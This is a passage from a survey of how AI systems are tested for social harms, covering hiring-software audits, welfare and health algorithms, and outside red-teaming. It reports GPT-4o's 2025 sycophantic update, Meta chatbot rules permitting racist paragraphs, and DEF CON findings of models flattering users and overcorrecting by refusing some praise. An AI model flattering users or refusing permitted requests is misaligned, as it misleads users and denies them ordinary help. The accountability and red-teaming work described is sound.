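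*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, warns that pooling people by demographic group can harden the boundaries between groups, hide the variation within them and produce stereotypes. Jury learning partly avoids this by modelling individuals. Discussion may also help, since it can bring out reasons that a vote doesn't record. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, cites research in conflict zones where annotators disagreed about hate speech in up to 71% of cases, and only discussion among local experts could resolve the differences. But discussion is slow, and confident speakers may dominate it. The review also describes paid annotators who hide their own views and guess what the client wants, for fear of not being paid. Making a panel more diverse won't help much if its members don't feel free to disagree.

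The most serious danger is that a rule meant to protect minorities could silence them. If any group can have an output removed, groups that dislike one another can veto each other's speech. Mishra and colleagues discuss an earlier dataset of 107,620 online comments in which religious raters were more likely to give high toxicity scores. Some of these raters might object to any picture of a gay couple, so a group-level threshold could remove pictures that many gay people want to see. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, which has the same weakness. The added rules can only make a verdict stricter, so no group can use them to argue that something the majority finds offensive is harmless.

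A developer could limit this by giving extra weight only to the people an output is about. Gordon and colleagues' system allows for this, for example by adding religious jurors when a comment concerns religion. This would help with the picture of the gay couple, but it would work less well for a woman who criticises the religion she grew up in, because the jury would consist largely of people she was criticising.

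Whatever rule it chooses, a developer should also measure how often its filters remove harmless material by or about each group. Munir and colleagues report that automatic filters for cleaning image datasets disproportionately exclude LGBTQ+ people and older women. Aroyo and colleagues cite research in which raters biased against African American English overestimated the harm in posts written in the dialect. That bias carried over into automatic hate-speech detectors, to the disadvantage of the Black users who wrote the posts. Adding a component that recognised the dialect reduced the problem.

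## Outside tests of deployed systems

Many social harms appear only once a system is making decisions about real people, and outsiders rarely get to measure those decisions. The largest study of this kind, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined about 4 million job applications that the company Pymetrics screened for 156 employers. Pymetrics had already described how it tested for bias and had paid a university to check those tests. Readers can therefore compare the developer's assessment, the audit of it and what happened to applicants.

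### How Pymetrics tested its models

Like HireVue, Pymetrics sells employers software that screens candidates, but it scores them on short online games instead of interviews. In one game, candidates pop balloons, which the company treats as a measure of their tolerance for risk. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how it built a model for each job:

1. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's high-performing staff play the games.
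2. Pymetrics picks a comparison group from its database of past players, to stand in for the people likely to apply.
3. It trains a model to tell the two groups apart. Applicants who play like the successful staff get higher scores.
4. It tests the model on a third set of past players, typically more than 10,000 people who have given their gender and ethnicity, with equal numbers from each group that the EEOC recognises.

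By default, Pymetrics' software recommended applicants who scored above the 50th percentile and highly recommended those above the 70th. A model had to achieve an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at both cut-offs. If it failed, staff looked for a version that passed, and if they couldn't find one, the company didn't release a model. Pymetrics also said it rechecked its models every year using real applicants and replaced any that failed.

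This procedure is fairly demanding, with a numerical threshold and a rule against releasing models that miss it. Its weak point is the fourth step, because the people in the test were not applying for the job. Applicants for a junior finance job, for example, may play the games differently from the average past player, so a model could pass the test and still produce a large gap when an employer used it.

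### What the university audit checked

Computer scientists at Northeastern University audited this process in summer 2020 and published the results in 2021. They investigated five questions:

- **Did the code calculate impact ratios correctly?** It did, for two genders and five racial and ethnic groups.
- **Did the models use demographic data to score people?** They did not. Pymetrics used such data only to test them.
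- **Could an employer trick the system into approving a biased model?** The auditors tried to do this with manipulated data about existing staff, but the code either corrected the bias or failed to produce a model that passed.
- **Could human error let a biased model through?** Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. But staff had to complete a checklist of over 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed, and the auditors thought this was reasonable protection.
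- **Did the handling of missing data distort the tests?** Players sometimes skipped part of a game, and some groups did so more than others. Pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value. The auditors tried other methods on one model, which still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

The auditors concluded that Pymetrics had passed, subject to substantial limits on what they had examined. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test intersectional groups. They also didn't audit the yearly rechecks or investigate whether the games predict job performance.

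Pymetrics had been interested in examining combinations of race and gender, but Wilson and colleagues explain that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have led to a legal dispute. This is a different version of the liability argument, in which the law discourages a developer from looking for a harm even when it wants to.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a research agreement with the university, and Wilson has published the contract and budget in *Algorithm Audits*. The university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Pymetrics didn't know which tests the auditors would run and couldn't stop them from publishing bad results, although it had 30 days to fix any problem before they disclosed it. These are good safeguards for a second-party assessment. They protected the answers to the five questions from the company's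 influence, but they couldn't make up for the auditors' agreement not to ask other questions.

The auditors warned that the test in the fourth step could be flawed if the past players didn't resemble future applicants, and they considered the yearly rechecks a reasonable safeguard. But they hadn't examined those rechecks, and the software's fairness to real applicants depended largely on them.

### How an average hides a gap

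Suppose a company screens applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants | White pass rate | Black applicants | Black pass rate | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 500 | 60% | 100 | 72% | 1.00 |
| Job B | 500 | 50% | 100 | 35% | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 55% | 200 | 53.5% | 0.97 |

Overall, 550 of 1,000 white applicants and 107 of 200 Black applicants pass, so the combined ratio is 0.535 ÷ 0.55, or 0.97, which looks almost perfectly fair. In job B, however, the ratio is well below 0.8, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The high pass rate in job A hides the low one in job B, but it doesn't help the people job B's model rejected.

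Combining results from different jobs can also make a system look biased when it isn't. Suppose a system passes 80% of applicants for one job and 40% for another, regardless of race. If 300 white and 100 Black applicants apply for the first job, and 100 white and 300 Black applicants apply for the second, 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants will pass overall. The Black pass rate is then 0.71 times the white pass rate, even though the two rates are equal within each job. Testing each job separately is therefore more accurate, and doesn't always count against the developer.

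It requires enough applicants. If job B had only 40 Black applicants and 14 of them passed, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard. A careful tester would have to leave that job out of the count.

### What the job-level data showed

Bommasani and colleagues obtained Pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 1,746 jobs. The average job had 2,404 applications, and the software recommended 58% of them. The researchers treated the rest as rejections because employers were unlikely to review so many applications by hand.

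Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90, which would not normally attract scrutiny. The researchers then separately tested each job for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a job as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they applied a correction designed to keep the expected share of false alarms to 5% or less.

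| Group | Jobs tested | Jobs with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those jobs | Share of the group's applicants who tried for at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The 26% is a share of applications from Black applicants, although some accounts, including Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describe it as a share of the applicants themselves. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 jobs that the researchers could test, not of all 1,746.

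The affected jobs received 39,986 applications from Black people. If the software had recommended these applications at the same rate as the most-selected group's, it would have recommended another 11,513 of them, or about 29 in every 100. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

The affected jobs make up about a tenth of the total but account for a quarter of Black people's applications because they were unusually popular. They averaged about 490 applications from Black people, compared with an average of at most 200 across all the tested jobs. This is partly a result of the method, since a gap is easier to confirm in a job with many applicants. Jobs with fewer applicants may have had similar gaps that the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of jobs with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to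 136, though more of those would be false alarms.

The problem affected Black applicants in 17% of the computing and mathematical jobs tested and about 14% of those in business and finance, but only 3% of sales jobs. These percentages are based on small numbers of affected jobs (eight in computing and two in sales), and more than half of the tested jobs had no occupation code.

Only 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers think this makes their totals too low, since they couldn't count affected people who hadn't answered and had to leave out jobs with too few answers. That is probably right for the number of people affected, but the measured gaps could be too large or too small if applicants who answered differed from those who didn't.

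### Why the audit and the job-level data disagree

The two studies are compatible. Wilson and colleagues checked before release whether models passed when tested on past players, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to real applicants afterwards. The results most likely differ because the past players and the applicants weren't alike.

Pymetrics used the same set of past players to search for a fair model and to test the final one, so some models may have been fairer to the people in that set than to others. This effect was probably small because the set had more than 10,000 people. Some employers also asked for customised models, which the audit's conclusions didn't cover.

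Nobody has established why the models favoured some groups. In an interview with Smith in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), Bana guessed that some ways of playing the games act as proxies for race; for instance, people who have never gone hungry may be more willing to take risks. She also suggested that the staff on whom Pymetrics trained its models weren't very diverse. Both explanations are plausible, but she stressed that the study has no causal evidence.

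It also can't show that the software made hiring less fair than it would otherwise have been. Stanford HAI's summary goes too far in describing the tools as increasing racial bias, because the researchers didn't know how the same employers would have screened these applicants without Pymetrics. People also discriminate when they screen applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment with fictitious applications to large US companies, which found discrimination against people with distinctively Black names in 7% of jobs. That figure isn't comparable with the 10.6%, since the two studies measured different things.

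Adverse impact also does not prove that an employer broke the law. The business-necessity defence might apply, and the study has no data on whether the games identify good workers. Only about a third of the applicants who gave their country were in the US, so American employment law may not apply to some of the jobs.

Employers could fill part of this gap themselves. Bana advises them to let a random selection of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how those applicants do. This would help employers estimate the false negative rate.

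### Black women and Black men

The audit left out intersectional groups, but the job-level study tested them. About 44% of applications from Black women went to jobs with adverse impact on Black women, and about 35% of applications from Black men went to jobs with adverse impact on Black men. A test of gender alone would have missed almost all of this adverse impact, since less than 1% of women's applications went to jobs with adverse impact on women.

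These figures overstate how much larger the disparities are when race and gender are combined. Both are higher than the 26% for Black applicants as a whole, which would be impossible if the researchers had only split that result by gender. They are higher mainly because the benchmark changed. Each ratio compares a group's selection rate with the top group's, and dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the top rate, partly by chance, which lowers the other groups' ratios. Even white men's overall ratio (0.92) was lower than that of white applicants as a whole (0.96).

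The difference between Black women and Black men is more informative, because the researchers measured both against the same set of groups. They found adverse impact against Black women in 8.5% of the jobs tested, compared with 9.7% for Black men. But the jobs that affected Black women attracted more of their applications. Black men therefore appear to fare worse when jobs are counted, and Black women when applications are counted, so a developer that reports only one of these counts could mislead readers.

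### Rejection by every employer

Because many employers bought software from the same company, Bommasani and colleagues could also follow people who applied for several jobs. Of those who made four applications, the software rejected 10% every time. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, and the software rejected 4% of them, about 20 people, every time.

If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, the average rate, only about 3% of people would be rejected four times in a row. The researchers also calculated this using each job's actual rejection rate, and again found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

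Pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them instead of assessing applicants afresh each time. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers that shared a model could get exactly the same score from both.

But repeated rejection could also occur because some applicants were less suited to the jobs. Suppose half of applicants have a 20% chance of rejection each time and the other half have a 64% chance. Even if every employer decides independently, about 8% of applicants will be rejected four times in a row. The researchers accept that they can't measure applicants' quality. They point out that in the experiment with fictitious applications, repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict, but its designers had made those applications equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so Pymetrics probably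 doesn't account for all of the contrast.

The researchers also asked Pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 models. This worked for 939 people, all of whom passed at least 52 models. Under more realistic assumptions about where people apply, someone would need to make 25 applications to reduce the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

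A developer could easily overlook the harm of repeated rejection even if it tested every model thoroughly. Each employer sees only its own applicants, and an impact ratio for one job can't show whether the same people are being rejected elsewhere. Only the company that supplies the models to all the employers has the records to check.

### Two earlier cases

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of software that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. A developer who checked only the accuracy of these predictions would have found nothing wrong. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the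 same score.

Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the software selected automatically. The researchers calculated that the share would rise to 46.5% if sicker Black patients replaced healthier white patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. When they told the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. A revised version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84% in a test.

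This is good evidence for the proxy argument. The manufacturer had the data to find the problem and could greatly reduce it by changing what the software predicted. That suggests the original choice of proxy mattered more than any unavoidable conflict between fairness and accuracy. The evidence doesn't show whether anyone at the company had noticed the problem earlier.

The other case, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Buolamwini and Gebru, shows what can happen after researchers publicly name companies. They tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs were wrong less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but far more often for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

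| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |

The second test also included Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. The companies named in the first test did better, which suggests that publicity helped, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The second test also reused the same photographs, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other pictures. Amazon objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version of its software.

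IBM's response to the first results allows an unusually direct comparison between a developer's estimate and an outsider's. IBM tested a new version of its program on similar photographs and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini later measured 17.0%, almost five times as high. Differences in the photographs or the program's settings might explain some of this gap, so it doesn't show that IBM misreported its results. But anyone who relied on IBM's figure would have expected far fewer errors for these women than Raji and Buolamwini found.

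### What the developer already knew

None of these tests shows what the developer believed before outsiders published their results. The evidence about Pymetrics comes closest, because some of its internal instructions are public. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, a report to the company by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, quotes its guide to fairness testing. The guide told staff to calculate impact ratios separately for every combination of job and location, which is the kind of test that later revealed the gaps.

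The company had also calculated at least some of the results. In an earlier analysis of jobs at 26 employers, its researchers worked out a ratio for each model and published the average. The average for Black candidates compared with white candidates was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across 52 models. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about a tenth of them would have been below 0.8. This is a rough estimate, because the ratios may not have followed a bell curve and the average gave more weight to some models than others. But the company's researchers must have had the individual ratios, and readers who saw only the average could easily have concluded that no job had a problem.

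Pymetrics may have found gaps in its yearly rechecks and replaced the models, but the job-level study would still count the applications that the old models had rejected. It may have lacked demographic data for some jobs, since employers could stop it from collecting any. Or it may have skipped some checks, or found gaps and done nothing. The first two explanations would reflect fairly well on the company and the last two badly. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell which was right because they had scores and recommendations, but not the results of the rechecks or any record of what staff did about them.

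Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond when *Fortune* asked for comment on the findings (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). Under its agreement with the researchers, Pymetrics could review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but it couldn't veto the results. It could also start fixing any problems and have the paper describe its efforts, but the paper doesn't describe any.

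Harver's more recent figures look better. Pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises a 2025 audit of applications from 2024, carried out to comply with a New York City law. The software recommended 59.0% of Black applicants, the highest rate among the four largest racial and ethnic groups. In the earlier data, their rate was the lowest. The models may have improved, or the mix of jobs and applicants may have changed. The summary combines all jobs, so it can't show whether some still have large gaps between groups.

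Harver ran those tests itself, and the auditor checked its methods and a sample of its data. The auditor declined to certify that the model was "bias-free", but Harver's summary for customers describes its tools as "fair and unbiased". Employers may well accept such descriptions. In her interview with Smith, Bana said that people tend to take an audit at face value, and that she had expected Pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

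She may have been right about that, so other companies' software could be worse. Pymetrics let outsiders inspect its code and later gave researchers millions of records, which a company with more to hide would be less likely to do. But its games differ from software that reads CVs or scores interviews, so its results may not show whether other products are better or worse. Outsiders can't easily find out, because they usually have to buy hiring software to test it, and convincing game results are harder to fake than a CV. Bommasani and colleagues also worry that their findings will make other companies less willing to share data, which is partly why they want legislators to consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

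## Case reports from inside organisations

Leaked documents and first-hand accounts sometimes show what a developer knew before it released a system. They help distinguish three failures that look alike from outside: the developer never looked for a harm, saw signs of it but gave them too little weight, or knew about it and did not disclose it. Better tests would help a developer that never looked for a harm, but they would not make a developer disclose one it already knew about.

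Most known cases are failures, because journalists rarely hear about harms that developers fixed before launch. These cases therefore show how errors happen but not how often they do.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how its staff had assessed the update.

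OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour. Experienced staff also chatted with the model to judge how it felt to use. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The blind-spot argument doesn't explain this well, because the company had thought of the harm and still didn't test for it.

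OpenAI also had a warning from some expert testers, who said the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the tests looked good and users seemed to like it. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

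The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks made the model more agreeable, and its A/B tests use the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well in the tests through the same flattery that made it harmful.

The decision to release the update despite testers' doubts is easy to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they had doubts about every update, their doubts about this one would mean little. But a short delay would have let staff find out what the testers had noticed.

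By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over bad behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. The account is unusually frank, but OpenAI chose what to include and did not report how many people the update harmed or who they were.

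### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* revealed an internal document about what Meta's chatbots could say, which Meta confirmed was authentic. According to the fuller version of the story in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the rules ran to more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them.

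Meta's internal rules for chatbots banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of protected characteristics, such as race. A chatbot could, for example, write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* quotes the sample answer, which cites average IQ scores and concludes, "That's a fact." The rules did not allow chatbots to dehumanise people, for instance by calling them monkeys.

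Meta's staff had evidently considered this kind of output and decided to allow it. If they underestimated the harm, they misjudged it rather than overlooked it. In their defence, the document says that the outputs it permits aren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and a chatbot that will write any argument on request could help someone who wants to rebut one. But the sample answer presented the claim as true. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, also pointed out that producing such material is different from letting users post it.

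The rules defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. A policy rater who followed them would therefore have marked the racist paragraph as safe. The document doesn't show how often the chatbots wrote such things.

After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta didn't comment on the race example. Stone said the company hadn't revised the other passages Reuters had flagged, and Meta declined to share the updated rules.

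The public learned of the exception only through a leak, but this isn't clear evidence that Meta concealed a harm. The staff who approved the rules may not have thought the exception was harmful.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Three months earlier, Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews. In these reviews, the company checks whether changes to its products could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before Meta could release it. The new process has three steps:

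1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system gives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them.
3. The team confirms that it has met these requirements, then launches.

Humans still review some projects, including those that involve new risks, but the product team now decides whether to ask for a human review. Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audited them, but internal documents showed it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

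Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. A team that overlooks a harm won't mention it in the questionnaire, and a team in a hurry has a reason not to ask for a human review.

Automation could still improve the reviews. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said it could reduce duplicated work, though it would need human checks. If reviewers spend less time on trivial changes, they can examine risky ones more closely.

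Whether this works depends on how well the automated process identifies risky changes. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, of which 20 would cause serious harm, and the process wrongly treats five of those 20 as low-risk. If staff later audit a random tenth of the low-risk changes, they have a 59% chance of missing all five. Audits could do better by concentrating on sensitive subjects, but only if staff already knew which subjects were sensitive.

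In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Humans would still review "high or novel risk" products. In an internal memo, Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for products, said that better technology and standardised reviews had reduced the need for some roles, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. The cuts make it less likely that automation has given reviewers more time for difficult cases.

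Protti also wrote that the new process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". This may well be true, since software applies a fixed requirement more consistently than people do. But, like OpenAI's policy-based safety tests, a compliance check can miss harms that its requirements leave out. Meta told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that humans assess any issues the automated review flags, including those outside its scope. This helps only if the team's answers reveal the issue.

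Two reports from November 2026 describe further problems at Meta, though neither tests the automated reviews. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) found internal posts in which employees worried that the company's new Muse agent was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. The posts show that staff noticed a possible harm, but they don't show what reviewers knew before launch.

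The other report, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), covers employees' claims to *The Guardian* that the AI systems replacing human moderators struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when they act against violating content, and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be right if the systems perform worse than Meta's averages in less common languages.

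### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's city government took much more care with Smart Check, software it began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, but they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they examine. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people while catching a larger share of errors.

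The model scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, age and nationality. The city assessed its effects on privacy and human rights and consulted several bodies, including its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, which approved the project.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. Its feedback led the city to use fewer variables and exclude age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

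When fraud is that rare, even an accurate screener will mostly flag innocent people. Out of 1,000 applications, a screener that catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones and about 49 others, so about two-thirds of the people it flagged would be innocent. Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so the share of people it flagged wrongly could have been lower.

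The city went ahead and tested the model in May 2022. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an independent analysis, shows how much the result depended on the choice of measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
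| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, which shows that the model was wrong more often when it flagged a Dutch applicant. The measures conflict because the two groups differed in how often applicants needed investigating. The figures imply rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, although the city admitted that judging who needed investigating was partly subjective.

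The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each whole group, so that no group would bear more of the burden of needless investigations. By this measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which developers rarely do, and found that they showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

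To correct the model, staff changed the weight of past cases in its training, for instance by giving less weight to cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had needed investigating. This removed most of the gap by nationality. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Dutch government's public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics" and chose applications better than staff did (City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*).

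In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. Bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was set too low and that this probably explains the extra flags, but it would not explain why the bias reversed.

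The city had also failed to check for bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction for nationality had widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. Its analysis is limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city ran the journalists' tests itself and couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on it and another €35,000 on Deloitte. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city had overestimated its model, but it ran a test that could show the mistake and acted on the result.

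The council had been right to worry about discrimination, though it hadn't predicted which groups would suffer. Stopping the project didn't remove the bias from the welfare system, because the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions had been biased in the city's own tests. Some of the team had wanted about another year to improve the model.

### San José's street cameras

From December 2023 to July 2024, San José, California, used cameras on city vehicles to test whether AI could spot potholes, rubbish and parking violations. The companies involved also trained their software to detect tents and vehicles that people were living in. Meanwhile, the research institute Data & Society worked with the city and local organisations to assess the project's effects.

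Residents feared that the city would use the technology to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. The city later shifted its focus from encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, credit this shift less to the assessment than to a front-page *Guardian* story that raised many of the same concerns. Their account is credible because they worked on the assessment and had little reason to play down its influence.

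The technology's poor performance may also have mattered. It identified potholes with 97% accuracy but lived-in vehicles with only 12.5%, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises the city's status report. The city removed encampment detection from the pilot because of limited capacity as well as privacy concerns.

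It's also unclear how far the city narrowed the project. The City of San José's September 2025 press release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, still lists lived-in vehicles among the things the system can spot. It gives the accuracy for potholes and rubbish but omits the 12.5% figure. The city had disclosed that figure in its status report, but someone who read only the press release would have got a much better impression of the system.

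The residents' fears about enforcement also had some basis. The city's rules for the pilot prohibited active monitoring for law enforcement but allowed the police to request stored footage (City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*). The rules required the city to delete footage or remove identifying details within a month, which would limit what the police could obtain.

Other researchers are now trying to detect lived-in vehicles in San José for a different purpose. *Neighborhood Drive*, from Stanford's Structures as Sensors Lab, describes a project to help outreach workers find homeless people. The project also surveys some of them about privacy. The system removes faces and number plates, but a map of where people sleep could still help someone who wanted to force them to leave.

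Data & Society ran similar assessments of a service for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa and a wellness company's product in San Francisco. According to its *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, participants without technical expertise identified risks that a technical audit alone would miss, such as retraumatising survivors. But Data & Society concluded that such findings have influence only when supported by outside pressure, such as news coverage or a policy mandate.

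Data & Society has since published the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), a guide for governments that want to consult residents before they adopt a system. Young and Kneese also recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, publish early findings and consider working with journalists. They acknowledge that assessors who work with journalists could lose the cooperation they need to examine a system at all.

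## Red-teaming by outsiders

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output in order to find its faults. Outsiders can look for some harms this way without seeing a developer's records, because they only need to use the system. Developers also red-team their own systems, but if their staff share blind spots, people with other backgrounds should find harms that the staff would not have thought to test for.

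### How an exercise runs

An exercise for social harms usually has six steps:

1. Organisers recruit people, for their technical skill, their knowledge of a culture or their experience of discrimination.
2. They assign each person a harm and a group, such as stereotypes about older women, or let participants choose.
3. Participants talk to the system and flag replies that they think are harmful.
4. Judges decide which of the flagged replies really are faults.
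5. Organisers report the faults to the developer and sometimes publish them.
6. Someone repeats the tests after the developer has changed the system.

Organisers can run the first five steps well and still change nothing, because usually only the developer can repair the model.

### DEF CON, 2023 and 2024

The best-known early exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to the organisers' summary, *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (OODA Loop, 2024). The models' developers included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

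Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that 76% of attempts to show faulty maths succeeded, compared with 24% of attempts to make a chatbot claim that one group of people was less valuable than another. Attempts to show overcorrection, such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise a majority, succeeded 40% of the time. These results suggest that developers had already worked to reduce the most blatant prejudice and had sometimes gone too far.

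Subtler bias was easier to find. People tend to share opinions and personal details with a chatbot, and the organisers found that models often told users what they seemed to want to hear. An ordinary user can therefore get a biased answer without trying.

The organisers could not easily compare developers. The conversations were not labelled with developers' names, and some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others had supplied products with extra safety layers. Staff from Google and Cohere, which had both supplied models, helped write the report, although the authors describe their analysis as independent.

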